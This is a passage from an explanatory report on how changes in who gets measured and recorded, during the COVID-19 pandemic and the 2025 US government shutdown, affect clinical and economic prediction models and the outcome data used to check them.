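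The studies above also compare patients in ordinary times. They show that sick patients get more tests than healthy ones when staff can give them more attention. They cannot show how the total number of tests changes when most patients are sick at once, and during the pandemic some hospital staff did record less in patients' charts.

Most of this research concerns the measurements that go into a model, but overseers also need outcomes to check its output. Sisk and colleagues excluded methods for outcomes whose presence or absence is informative. Extra measurements can still affect oversight indirectly, because many models use the presence of a measurement as a sign of illness.

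### How models learn from missing values

Sisk and colleagues searched the health literature for methods that use informative presence or observation to predict a patient's risk. They selected 36 articles from 6,127 search results and the citations they followed up, then sorted the articles into eight modelling strategies under three headings. Their running example is a model that predicts death in intensive care from blood pressure, which every patient has on record, and bilirubin, a blood test of liver function that only some patients get.

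The most common approach, which 24 of the 36 articles took, adds a description of the measuring to the model's inputs. At its simplest this is a missing indicator, M, which is 1 if nobody measured the patient's bilirubin and 0 if somebody did:

log-odds of death = β₀ + β₁ × bilirubin + β₂ × blood pressure + γ × M

The analyst fills the empty bilirubin field with a placeholder, such as zero or the average, and the model learns γ from past patients to account for the difference in risk. The analyst can also replace M with a summary, such as the number of bilirubin tests in the first 24 hours.

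Methods under the second heading account for which values are missing when modelling the data. One option is to fit separate models for patients with and without a bilirubin result. This is simple with one optional test, but ten optional tests can produce 1,024 patterns of missing values, most of them rare. Another is to include in the estimation the probability that a value is missing, but this requires assumptions that researchers cannot test with the data.

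The third heading covers models with a hidden variable that stands for the patient's underlying condition. In one model, by Alaa and colleagues, a patient moves between four states ranging from stable to deteriorating. Each state has its own typical rate of measurement, so a burst of tests shifts the estimate towards deterioration. Joint models similarly link separate equations for the outcome and the measuring through a quantity specific to each patient. These methods can represent changes over time that a simple count would miss, but they take a lot of computation. Sisk and colleagues cite two comparisons in which joint models predicted little better than simple summaries of repeated measurements.

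They regard informative measurement as an opportunity to improve prediction, but warn that its relation to the outcome is unlikely to be causal. For example, a bilirubin test doesn't cause illness. The value of γ depends on why staff at a particular hospital order the test, so it may be wrong at another hospital or after a change in practice.

### When the reason for measuring changes

Such changes can happen without a crisis. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of nurses who have to tick a box for routine patient checks because it counts towards their performance evaluation, which could make a previously informative pattern uninformative. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses.

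Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated how a change of this kind affects a model. He used only synthetic data and chose the rules that generated them, so he knew every patient's true risk.

He first created 20,000 patients with two characteristics, P and U, each a random number between 0 and 1. P stands for something a doctor can measure, such as cholesterol. U stands for everything else that affects the patient's risk and never reaches the record. The probability of the outcome, such as heart disease, was

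P(outcome) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−5 + 3P + 5U)))

so about 34 percent of patients had it. The probability that P was missing from the record was

P(missing) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 2P − 2U − 4PU)))

which left P missing for about half of them. Under these rules a patient with P and U both at 0.2 has a 3 percent risk of the outcome and an 88 percent chance that P is missing. With both at 0.8, the risk is 80 percent and the chance that P is missing is only 6 percent. This imitates a doctor who senses which patients are at risk and mostly measures those.

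Groenwold then fitted a model that predicts the outcome from P and an indicator of whether P was missing, with zero in place of each missing value. He simulated another 20,000 patients using the same rules for P, U and the outcome, but varied which patients had P measured. Depending on the version, the doctors measured P as before, in everyone, in a random half of patients, or in no one.

He scored the model mainly by its c-statistic and its calibration-in-the-large. The c-statistic, another name for the AUC, measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. Calibration-in-the-large measures whether the predicted risks are right on average. It is zero when they are, negative when they are too high, and positive when they are too low. The average predicted risks below are calculated from the mean errors he reports.

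| Who gets measured after deployment | c-statistic | Calibration-in-the-large | Average predicted risk (actual: about 34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly patients at risk, as before | 0.699 | 0.019 | about 34% |
| Everyone | 0.663 | −0.467 | about 44% |
| A random half | 0.541 | 0.119 | about 32% |
| No one | 0.500 | 0.782 | about 19% |

While the old pattern held, the model did better than one Groenwold built and tested with P known for everyone, which scored 0.663. The missing indicator carried information about U, which P alone does not.

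When doctors measured everyone, the model ranked patients as well as the complete-data model did, but it overestimated their risk by about 10 percentage points on average. It had learned how P relates to risk from patients whom a doctor had thought worth measuring, and those patients had a higher U. Collecting more data therefore made the predictions less accurate on average. A hospital might make a similar change during an epidemic by testing every patient on arrival.

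When doctors measured a random half of patients, the model ranked patients by risk only slightly better than guessing. It still gave every unmeasured patient a risk of about 19 percent, although many were now at high risk, and it ranked those high-risk patients below healthier patients who had been measured. When doctors measured no one, the model gave every patient the same 19 percent, so it could not rank them and its average prediction was far too low. A shortage of test supplies could have this effect.

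About half of the values are missing whether doctors follow the original pattern or measure at random. A hospital that tracked only the share of missing values would therefore see no change while the c-statistic fell from 0.699 to 0.541. Tracking the measured values as well would give it a better chance of noticing, because the average measured P would fall once doctors stopped concentrating on patients at risk.

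Groenwold also tried methods that do not treat a gap as a signal, including multiple imputation, which fills each gap with a plausible value estimated from the other data. Imputation scored 0.622 under the original pattern and 0.663 when values were missing at random. The second figure is probably too favourable, because the imputation used the outcome as well as P, and nobody knows a real patient's outcome at the time of prediction. No method did best in every scenario. Groenwold stresses that this is one artificial dataset, so the simulation shows that a change in measuring can ruin a model, but not how often or how badly this happens in practice.

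A prediction model can itself change who gets measured, which Groenwold calls "the curse of knowing". Once doctors learn that cholesterol helps predict risk, they may measure it in more patients, which changes what a missing measurement means. He expects this to be more likely with a paper score chart, where doctors can see every input, than with software that calculates risk in the background. But software can create a feedback loop of another kind. Sisk and colleagues describe how clinicians may monitor a patient more closely because the predicted risk is high. If the model uses frequent monitoring as a predictor of higher risk, the extra measurements raise the predicted risk again, even if the patient is no worse.

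### Whether models should ignore measurement patterns

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) found in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that building models that ignore who gets measured can make matters worse. They use "clinical presence" for the whole process by which patients and staff generate records, and "clinical presence shift" for a change in that process between where developers build a model and where people use it. They trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on those admitted at weekends, when the pattern of laboratory tests is different.

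Jeanselme and colleagues' model, DeepJoint, is a neural network that jointly predicts a patient's survival, the time until the next laboratory tests, and which of 21 possible tests staff will carry out. It was more robust to the shift from weekdays to weekends than models that left out the measurement process. The researchers conclude that ignoring clinical presence harms a model's performance both in its original setting and after a shift, contrary to the common view that leaving it out makes a model easier to transfer.

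This result may be consistent with Groenwold's. Doctors order fewer tests at weekends, but they presumably still order them because a patient seems ill, so a test remains a sign of illness. In Groenwold's harshest scenarios, it no longer is. The weekend experiment uses real patients, so it is better evidence about ordinary variation in hospital routine. But a weekend is a mild and familiar change, so the experiment provides little evidence about a crisis in which staff start ordering tests for entirely different reasons.

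A model can also depend on the pattern of gaps without using the gaps themselves to make predictions. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes models that learn to make little use of values that are likely to be missing. A decision tree trained this way might use one test result only after another that always came with it in the training data. If staff stop ordering the two together, the tree will need a value that isn't there. The paper acknowledges that these models, like those with indicators for missing values, can deteriorate when the pattern of missing values changes.

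The pattern of gaps can also matter when a hospital chooses between models. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) studies cases where developers compare models on data with one pattern of gaps, such as scattered single values, but the data in use have another, such as long unbroken stretches. The model that performs best in the comparison may then not perform best in use.

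Missing indicators sometimes improve predictions too little to justify the risk of using them. The study with the nurses' tick box example predicted bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins, and its three methods for handling missing data performed about equally well with and without the indicators. A hospital with similar results could leave them out and lose little accuracy. The study recommends regular updates where patterns change, but only after someone has examined why they changed.

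*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict which of 162 complications will appear in their records within two years. To limit the model's reliance on doctors' ordering habits, the team restricted it to 39 routine tests, averaged repeat measurements from the same day, and filled in every missing value. The model's input therefore doesn't show which tests a doctor ordered at a visit, but it still shows how many days had measurements and how far apart they were.

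Lübberstedt and colleagues built a model that used only the number of measurements and the length of time they covered. Its average AUC was 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model, so the amount of testing alone predicts complications fairly well. The full model also relies on the results themselves, since its score fell to 0.57 when the researchers shuffled which test was which. They call the availability and timing of tests "part of the signal, not a nuisance to remove", because testing becomes more frequent as the disease gets worse. If a crisis led doctors to order fewer tests for everyone, the model's predictions could change even if patients' health had not. A fall in laboratory testing during the pandemic did affect another model, which predicts deaths among cancer patients.

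## Which records became scarcer in recent crises, and which did not?

Hospital staff normally record more about patients who seem ill, but they could record either more or less overall when a crisis fills the wards. A crisis could also increase or reduce the household surveys, loan records and price statistics that people use to train other models and check their forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, and some from the US government shutdown of late 2025.

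### Nursing records

Nurses record many of their observations, such as temperature and blood pressure, in tables in the electronic record called flowsheets. In *EHR Documentation Frequency Changes Across the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Fan, Rossetti and colleagues tracked how often nurses at an academic medical centre in the US Midwest filled in ten groups of flowsheet entries. Nurses made more entries when the pandemic began, because patients needed more care, but significantly fewer once the hospital adopted "Surge Documentation", a policy that let them record less. The drop was most noticeable in entries unrelated to how ill patients were.

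Records at this hospital increased because of the extra work of the pandemic and decreased because of a management decision. Fan and colleagues conclude that nurses used their judgement about what mattered. The study covers only one hospital and counts entries without checking their accuracy.

Some surge policies also changed what a blank field meant. Epic (2020), which sells record software to hospitals, described the changes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where nurses only had to document abnormal values and could assess some items once per shift instead of twice. Suppose nurses take 100 temperatures, of which 80 are 37 °C and 20 are 39 °C. If they record all of them, the average is 37.4 °C. If they record only the fevers, the average is 39 °C, and software that filled each blank with that average would wrongly enter 39 °C for the other 80 readings.

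An analyst can allow for this only if they know when the policy was in force. The California Hospital Association's *Requesting a Program Flex for Surge Documentation* (2021) is a template for hospitals that want permission to record less. It has the chief nursing officer end the reduced standards once there are enough nurses, and the hospital note the dates either in the patient's medical record or in its own policies. If the dates are only in a policy, someone who later receives the data may never see them.

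Nursing leaders in Texas tried to agree on which fields to drop. *Crisis Documentation Strategies to Reduce Burden of Documentation During the Pandemic* (McBride, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2021) describes how a joint committee of two nursing associations started from Vanderbilt's draft procedure, then asked chief nursing officers and informatics leaders what their hospitals had cut or planned to cut. The committee counted a cut as agreed if at least 50 percent of respondents had changed their record system to allow it, even if the change was not yet in use. The main areas for cuts were the initial screening, the initial assessment, the plan of care and the discharge record.

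The committee also wanted to define the surge that would trigger the shorter forms, but McBride and colleagues report no agreed trigger. They mention that some states later defined a surge as COVID-19 patients filling more than 15 percent of a hospital's beds. Without a common trigger, two hospitals with the same number of patients could be using different forms, and the difference in their data could be mistaken for a difference in their patients. The 50 percent rule also measured only what hospitals were already doing. McBride and colleagues leave it to a national study to determine which fields hospitals can cut without endangering patients.

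Shorter forms also have a drawback. Serena Bumpus, one of the paper's co-authors, told MobiHealthNews that nurses know the record's layout as they would a familiar grocery store's, and have to search for things when it changes.

Rules were also relaxed outside Texas. *Clinician and Health Care Leaders' Experiences* (Moy, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) reports on 193 completed surveys, mostly from the United States. About 40 percent of respondents had experienced documenting only relevant positive findings, and 32 percent had experienced a waiver of the rule that nurses keep a care plan for each patient. About 46 percent had experienced looser requirements for quality assessment, through which a hospital might notice that a model is failing. The survey circulated through professional networks and social media, so these figures may not hold for clinicians in general.

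Other records grew. *Differences in physician electronic health record use by telemedicine intensity* reports that after the pandemic began, physicians at two academic centres spent 12 and 16 percent more time in the record system per eight hours of scheduled patient time. *COVID Impact on Physician EHR Workload*, which covers almost 500,000 US physicians from 2019 to 2022, also reports an overall increase. Physicians spend much of that time reading charts and answering messages, which does not necessarily produce more data about patients.

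*Challenges, strategies and consequences from the perspective of German nursing home managers* reports that many managers thought documentation could wait, yet the total amount grew because staff had to keep checking residents for infection. One home recorded the temperature, blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and blood oxygen of 17 residents twice a day for two weeks. That home would have had more data than usual for a model that predicts respiratory infection, but perhaps less for one that predicts falls.

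### Incident reports

Hospital incident reports cover near misses as well as harm. Near misses are useful for overseeing a model because they include cases where someone caught a bad output before it hurt a patient.

In England, health services send patient safety incident reports to a national database, mostly voluntarily. NHS England's *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2021) compares the first year of the pandemic with the year before.

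| Reported harm | April 2019 to March 2020 | April 2020 to March 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,609,520 | 1,462,118 | −9.2% |
| Low | 567,323 | 570,941 | +0.6% |
| Moderate | 59,594 | 64,055 | +7.5% |
| Severe | 5,919 | 5,884 | −0.6% |
| Death | 4,241 | 6,276 | +48% |

The total number of reports fell by 6.1 percent. Reports of harmless incidents fell by about 147,000, more than the total decrease. Part of the increase in reported deaths is related to the definition of an incident, which included COVID-19 infections that patients probably or definitely caught in hospital. NHS England reminded hospitals of this in October 2020 and March 2021.

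The share of reports involving moderate harm or worse rose from 3.1 to 3.6 percent. Care may have become more dangerous, or busy staff may have stopped reporting trivial incidents. NHS England had asked staff to keep reporting anything that worried them, but had also said that nobody should criticise them for what they chose to report. It warns against treating a fall in reports as an improvement in safety.

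A group of five London hospitals shows the same pattern. Denning, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *What Has Been the Impact of Covid-19 on Safety Culture*, found that staff filed fewer incident reports than the previous year's weekly average in each of the eight weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. In six of those weeks, the number was more than three standard deviations below that average. The fall was significant for reports of near misses and harmless incidents but not for reports of harm. Denning and colleagues could not tell whether staff had less time to report, thought reporting less important, or had fewer incidents to report because the hospitals had cancelled routine work.

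The last explanation fits one hospital well. *Impact of New Clinical Policies during the COVID-19 Pandemic on Clinical Incidents* (Atiomo, Weir and Kean, 2021) covers the maternity, gynaecology, children's and sexual health services of a Nottingham hospital. Incident reports fell from 826 in spring 2019 to 672 in spring 2020, but admissions and outpatient visits fell by about the same proportion. There were 2.09 reports per 100 admissions and visits in 2019 and 2.08 in 2020. However, these services admitted only 28 patients with COVID-19 during the study, so their staff may have been under less pressure than staff elsewhere.

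*The impact of COVID‐19 on a high‐volume incident learning system* (Jacqmin and Crosby, 2022) compares incident reports from the University of Wisconsin's radiotherapy department in the 18 months before the pandemic and the 18 months after it began. Reports fell by 23.4 percent, from 192 to 147 per 1,000 treatment-planning tasks. Lower activity does not explain the fall, because the rate is per task. Staff either made fewer mistakes per task or reported fewer of them.

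Reporting also fell where it was required by law. Pennsylvania is the only US state that requires acute-care facilities to report every event that harmed or could have harmed a patient (Kepner and Jones, *2020 Pennsylvania Patient Safety Reporting*, 2021). These facilities filed 278,548 reports in 2020. That was 5.3 percent fewer than in 2019, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. The decrease was close to that in England's mostly voluntary system. Pennsylvania's total was lower still in 2022, at 256,679, although Patient Safety Learning's *Patient safety trends in 2022* (2023) notes that reports of serious events rose that year. By 2024 the total had reached 315,418.

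Although organisations in England reported fewer incidents, the median time to report one fell from 21 to 19 days, according to NHS England's (2021) companion report on individual organisations. The number of reports fell by 21.5 percent in specialist hospitals but rose by 7.1 percent in ambulance services, which again suggests that some of the change reflected how much work these services were doing.

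Patients had fewer ways to complain. Atiomo and colleagues mention that the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates unresolved complaints about the NHS, accepted no new health complaints from 26 March to 30 June 2020. Some social media companies also cut back their handling of appeals that spring.

### Cancer diagnoses

A model that predicts cancer needs diagnoses as outcome labels, and a diagnosis requires someone to look for the disease. In *Undiagnosed Cancer Cases in the US During the First 10 Months*, Burus, Lei and colleagues (2024) estimated how many diagnoses the pandemic prevented. They fitted a time-series model to pre-pandemic monthly cancer rates from registries in 48 states and Washington, DC, and projected the rates expected without the pandemic. Diagnoses were 28.6 percent below the projection from March to May 2020, and still 6.3 percent below it from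 June to December. The shortfall over the ten months was 13.0 percent, or about 134,000 people.

Kim, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery From COVID-19–Related Disruptions in Cancer Detection*, used a longer trend and found that the rate of cancer diagnoses in 2020 was 8.6 percent below the projection. The rate was back in line with the projection in 2021, but it would have had to exceed the projection to make up for the missed diagnoses. They estimated that about 128,000 people were still undiagnosed at the end of 2021.

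The shortfall in diagnoses was largest for cancers that can go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues found that diagnoses of localised cancer fell by 12.5 percent in 2020, compared with 5.5 percent for cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body. Diagnoses of thyroid cancer fell by 16.7 percent and melanoma by 14.8 percent, but acute lymphocytic leukaemia by only 0.7 percent, probably because acute leukaemia quickly makes people very ill, whereas doctors often find thyroid cancer during a scan for something else. Among people under 20, diagnoses of all cancers combined fell by 1.5 percent.

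The missing labels can make a cancer model look worse or better than it is. Suppose it flags 100 people, 20 of whom have cancer. If doctors normally find all 20, its positive predictive value is 20 percent. If they find 28.6 percent fewer, as in the spring of 2020, the measured value drops to about 14 percent even though the model is as accurate as before. But the pandemic may also have increased the number of early cancers that both the model and the doctors miss, which would make the measured sensitivity too high, as with sepsis.

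The labels probably also became less representative of patients. *Disproportionate Impact of COVID-19 on Breast Cancer Diagnoses in Older Hispanic Women* reports that breast cancer diagnoses in 2020 were 13.4 percent below the number expected from the trend since 2001 for Hispanic patients and 10.5 percent below it for White patients. Among patients over 70, the shortfall was more than 13 percent.

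### Household surveys

The US government calculates the unemployment rate from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. Each spring the survey adds questions about income, which the Census Bureau uses for its official income and poverty figures. Interviewing for March 2020 began on the 15th, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *How Does the Pandemic Affect Survey Response* (2020). Five days later the Bureau stopped all home visits and closed its two telephone centres, and its interviewers worked only by phone for the rest of March and April.

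The response rate fell to 73.0 percent in March, about 10 percentage points lower than a year earlier, and to 69.9 percent in April. It fell most among households that interviewers would normally have visited. For households in their first month in the survey, the response rate was more than 20 percentage points lower than in recent months.

The Census Bureau could check whether the households that responded resembled those that didn't because it linked the sampled addresses to earlier census and survey answers and to W-2 forms, on which employers report each worker's pay to the tax authority. In 2020, the households that responded had higher earnings than those that didn't.

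The Bureau's usual weights correct for differences in age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. The Bureau found that earnings still predicted response after it accounted for these characteristics, so the usual weights did not fully correct for the low-income households that had not answered. It then used the linked records to calculate new weights that gave low-income respondents more influence.

The new weights lowered the estimate of median household income by 2.8 percent and raised the estimated poverty rate by about half a percentage point. The same procedure made no significant difference to either figure in 2017, 2018 or 2019. The 2020 survey asked about income in 2019, the year before the pandemic. The original figures showed real median income growing by 6.8 percent that year, while the corrected figures showed growth of 4.1 percent. Anyone checking a forecast of 4.1 percent against the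 original figures would have judged an approximately correct forecast to be badly wrong.

These data were missing not at random for anyone who had only the survey, but closer to missing at random for the Census Bureau, which also had the tax records. The Bureau's correction could still be inaccurate if something not captured in the linked records affected both people's income and whether they responded.

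The bias continued after interviewing resumed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *How Did the Pandemic Affect Survey Response* (2021) reports that the response rate recovered to 76.2 percent in March 2021 and 78.8 percent in April, but that the survey still overstated incomes by 1 to 2.5 percent. By March 2024 the response rate had dropped to 67 percent, lower than in March 2020. The Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2024) found that the survey had overstated incomes by about 2 to 3 percent since 2020. The bias changed little while the response rate rose and then fell, so the rate alone would have been a poor guide to the bias.

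The American Community Survey, which is much larger and provides figures for small areas, lost more of its data. The Population Reference Bureau's *Capturing COVID's Impact on the American Community Survey Across Counties* reports that completed interviews fell from 2.1 million in 2019 to 1.4 million in 2020. In several months the Census Bureau mailed no questionnaires. Respondents had more education and higher incomes than usual, and were more likely to be married. The Census Bureau adjusted for these differences, but it was concerned enough about nonresponse to withhold its standard one-year figures for 2020.

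The Census Bureau did publish figures that pool the five years from 2016 to 2020, but even these drew on 8.4 percent fewer interviews in the average county than the previous five-year figures. The largest percentage declines were in rural areas, and interviews in Hale County, Alabama, fell by 20.3 percent. California and Florida had similar declines despite responding to the pandemic very differently, although the analysts had expected the biggest declines where lockdowns were strict. PRB told users of the pooled figures to expect somewhat larger margins of error, so a model that relies on local statistics would have lost a little precision, especially in rural areas.

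The pandemic also led governments to start new surveys, some of which tested random samples of people for infection.

### Loans that could not go into default

Lenders use models to predict whether a borrower will default, which many define as falling 90 days behind on payments. In March 2020 the US government paused payments on most federal student loans. The CARES Act, a relief law Congress passed that month, also covered other lenders that let a borrower postpone payments. The lender had to keep reporting the account as current if it had been up to date before the agreement and the borrower kept to the agreement.

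Suppose 50 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers default in a normal year. In a crisis, 100 borrowers can't afford their payments, but 70 of them are allowed to pause payments, so the lender records only 30 defaults. The recorded default rate falls from 5 to 3 percent even though the share of borrowers who can't afford their payments has doubled. A model that still predicts 5 percent looks too pessimistic.

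Every borrower has a label, so a check for missing data would find nothing wrong. The labels are also correct, since nobody on a payment pause has defaulted. But they no longer indicate a borrower's ability to pay as they used to, just as a septic patient's record may show no shock because treatment prevented it. The lender could mark the paused accounts and treat their outcomes as unknown, but the remaining borrowers would mostly be people who hadn't needed a pause.

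For student loans, the labels took years to return. Payments resumed in October 2023, but the government did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus for another year. In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's credit data, the share of student debt at least 90 days overdue then jumped from under 1 percent at the end of 2024 to nearly 8 percent in early 2025. Many of the overdue borrowers had been behind for some time, so a lender that relied on their 2024 credit records would have underestimated the risk.

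### The missing month of 2025

Much of the US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on its funding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the country's employment and price figures, suspended most of its work. Nobody carried out the October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. The Bureau also published no overall consumer price index for October.

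The Bureau was able to collect the October job figures afterwards because employers keep payroll records, and it published them with those for November. But it could not send staff back to see what shops had charged in October. For some items, including rents, it carried earlier prices forward, and economists warned that this would hold down measured inflation for months.

No one can therefore ever score a forecast of October 2025 unemployment against the official rate. This gap is less likely to bias an evaluation than the gaps in the pandemic surveys, because it affected rich and poor households alike and did not depend on the unemployment rate. But October would have been a useful month for testing a model because it was unusual, with many federal employees off work.

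### What rose and what fell

Many of these changes followed a decision with a known date, such as a new charting policy or a halt to home visits. Overseers can log such a decision when it happens, but they can't easily log a gradual drop in how much tired staff write down.

| Record | Change | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' entries at a Midwest hospital | Rose, then fell | Patients needed more care, then the hospital relaxed its rules |
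| Physicians' time in the record system | Rose 12% and 16% at two centres | More chart review and messages |
| Infection checks in German nursing homes | Rose | Efforts to detect COVID-19 early |
| Reports of harmless incidents in England | Fell 9.2% | Less routine care, and perhaps less time to report |
| Reports of moderate harm or worse in England | Rose 9.3% | COVID-19 caught in hospital, and perhaps more harm |
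| US cancer diagnoses in 2020 | Fell 8.6% | Fewer screenings and medical visits |
| Response to the Current Population Survey, March 2020 | Fell about 10 points | Interviewers stopped visiting homes |
| American Community Survey interviews in 2020 | Fell by a third | No mailings in several months, fewer replies |
| Recorded defaults on paused loans | Fell | No payment was due |
| US unemployment rate and price index, October 2025 | Never published | Data collection stopped |
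| US payroll figures, October 2025 | Published late | Employers had kept the records |

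## How did clinical prediction models perform during the pandemic?

Some hospital models made more errors when the pandemic began, and others did about as well as before. The apparent size of the decline depends heavily on which measure of error the researchers chose. The researchers published their results between late 2021 and 2025, long after hospitals had to decide whether to keep trusting the models. In the spring of 2020, staff had little evidence beyond alert counts and their own impressions.

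### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported that the model was alerting too often. The university's hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the nurses' reports with the number of alerts. It covered four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 2019 to late April 2020. The researchers counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

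| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| First after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Second after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Third after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Fifth after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent, so the nurses were right that alerts had become more frequent. The share of patients with an alert was already rising in the first week after the first case, but the number of alerts looked normal because there were fewer patients.

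The researchers suggest that the share of patients with alerts rose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone and those who remained were sicker on average. This could account for part of the rise even if the model was working properly. If the 3,525 missing patients had all been people without alerts, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share from 9 to 14 percent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were sicker than those they replaced, from the model's errors on the new disease, or from both. Many of the new patients were certainly very ill, since more than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died.

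The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the model's errors rose. For example, if 150 of the original 953 alerts were correct, the positive predictive value was 16 percent. It would have fallen to 11 percent if 150 of the later 1,363 alerts were correct, or risen to 29 percent if 400 were. The alert counts are consistent with both possibilities, and they don't show how many septic patients the model missed.

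Even a correct alert might have been of little use. The researchers point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and that response may not suit patients with a virus. Correct alerts can also burden staff who are short of time. Michigan may therefore have had good reason to pause the alerts without knowing their accuracy. Any harm from the pause is unknown, because the study did not count septic patients whom an alert would have helped.

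### A cancer model with fewer blood tests

A shortage of measurements may have weakened a model at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. Before each appointment, the model estimated the patient's risk of dying within 180 days, using personal characteristics, other illnesses and laboratory results from the previous 180 days. If the estimate exceeded 10 percent, the clinic prompted the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues examined 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020 in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (2022).

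From June to December 2020, the model rated 28.2 percent of appointments as high-risk, compared with 35.0 percent before the pandemic. Its sensitivity fell from 58.8 to 42.3 percent.

Patients' ages, other illnesses and test values had hardly changed, but the share of appointments with no preceding laboratory test had risen from 17.7 to 24.1 percent. The model's average predicted risk was 1.5 percent for patients without tests, compared with 14.0 percent for patients with them. In 2020 a patient without recent tests might have been avoiding the clinic, but the missing tests still lowered the predicted risk.

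Missing tests probably explain less than half of the fall in risk scores. The average score fell by 2.2 percentage points, from 13.2 to 11.0 percent. Before the pandemic, appointments with tests had an average score of about 16 percent. Moving 6.4 percent of all appointments from that group to the group without tests would lower the overall average by about 0.9 points. The rest of the drop came from lower scores among patients who had tests, perhaps because they had fewer of them. Parikh and colleagues also suspect that the switch to telemedicine contributed. Telemedicine accounted for almost no appointments before the pandemic and 26.4 percent of later ones.

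The sensitivity figures may overstate the decline because they compare patients who appeared only before the pandemic with patients who appeared only in the later period. Many in the later group were probably new to the clinics and had short records, while the earlier group would have included long-standing patients. A model that relies on past records would do worse on new patients even without a pandemic. When the researchers scored a random appointment for each patient instead of the first one, sensitivity fell by less, from 71.5 to 59.8 percent.

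The share of appointments followed by a death within six months also fell, from 7.4 percent before the pandemic to 6.4 percent in the later period. This relative fall of 14 percent is close to the 17 percent fall in the average risk score, so the model's predictions roughly followed the recorded deaths. This may be why the journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), is more cautious than the preprint. It still reports a substantial and lasting fall in the number of patients the model identified as high-risk and lists fewer laboratory tests as a possible cause, but it adds that calibration and the model's overall ability to rank patients did not decline markedly.

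How serious the errors were therefore depends on whether the death records were complete. Parikh and colleagues took deaths from hospital records and a Social Security file, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some in the later period. They argue that complete records would probably have shown an even larger fall in sensitivity. They are right if the model had flagged fewer than 42 percent of the patients whose deaths went unrecorded, which seems likely because patients who lost contact with the clinics would have had few tests and low scores. But they did not estimate how many deaths were missing.

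### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Two studies from the Technical University of Munich examined models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital after an operation. The researchers built the models for the studies from past records, so doctors' reactions to the predictions could not affect patients' outcomes.

*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) trained two models on operations from June 2014 to March 2020 and tested them on later patients. One was a neural network, and the other used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The researchers measured performance with the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the death rate, here about 0.01.

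| Period | XGBoost AUC | XGBoost AUPR | Neural network AUC | Neural network AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.951 | 0.144 | 0.942 | 0.187 |
| First wave, April–May 2020 | 0.914 | 0.074 | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| June–September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.907 | 0.160 |
| Second wave, October 2020–May 2021 | 0.944 | 0.177 | 0.958 | 0.193 |
| June–October 2021 | 0.944 | 0.118 | 0.899 | 0.145 |

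The AUPR of both models fell by about half or more in the first wave and then recovered. But only 22 of the 2,251 first-wave patients died, so the first-wave scores are very uncertain. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.064 to 0.086 for the AUPR of 0.074. A standard formula produces exactly this interval for a sample of 2,251, but the precision of an AUPR depends mainly on the number of deaths. With a sample size of 22, the same formula gives about 0.02 to 0.28, a range that includes both pre-pandemic scores.

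The evidence that false alarms increased is firmer. At a fixed cut-off, the XGBoost model wrongly flagged 10.6 percent of survivors in the first wave, up from 7.3 percent before. With more than 2,200 survivors, this increase is unlikely to be due to chance. First-wave patients were older and more often severely ill, and the share of emergencies had risen from 18.0 to 22.8 percent, so more survivors resembled patients at risk. The model caught 17 of the 22 deaths, or 77 percent, compared with 72 percent before. However, the interval for the 77 percent figure runs from 55 to 92 percent, so the model could have become considerably worse at catching deaths. In a short crisis, a rise in false alarms is much easier to detect than a rise in missed deaths, because survivors far outnumber deaths.

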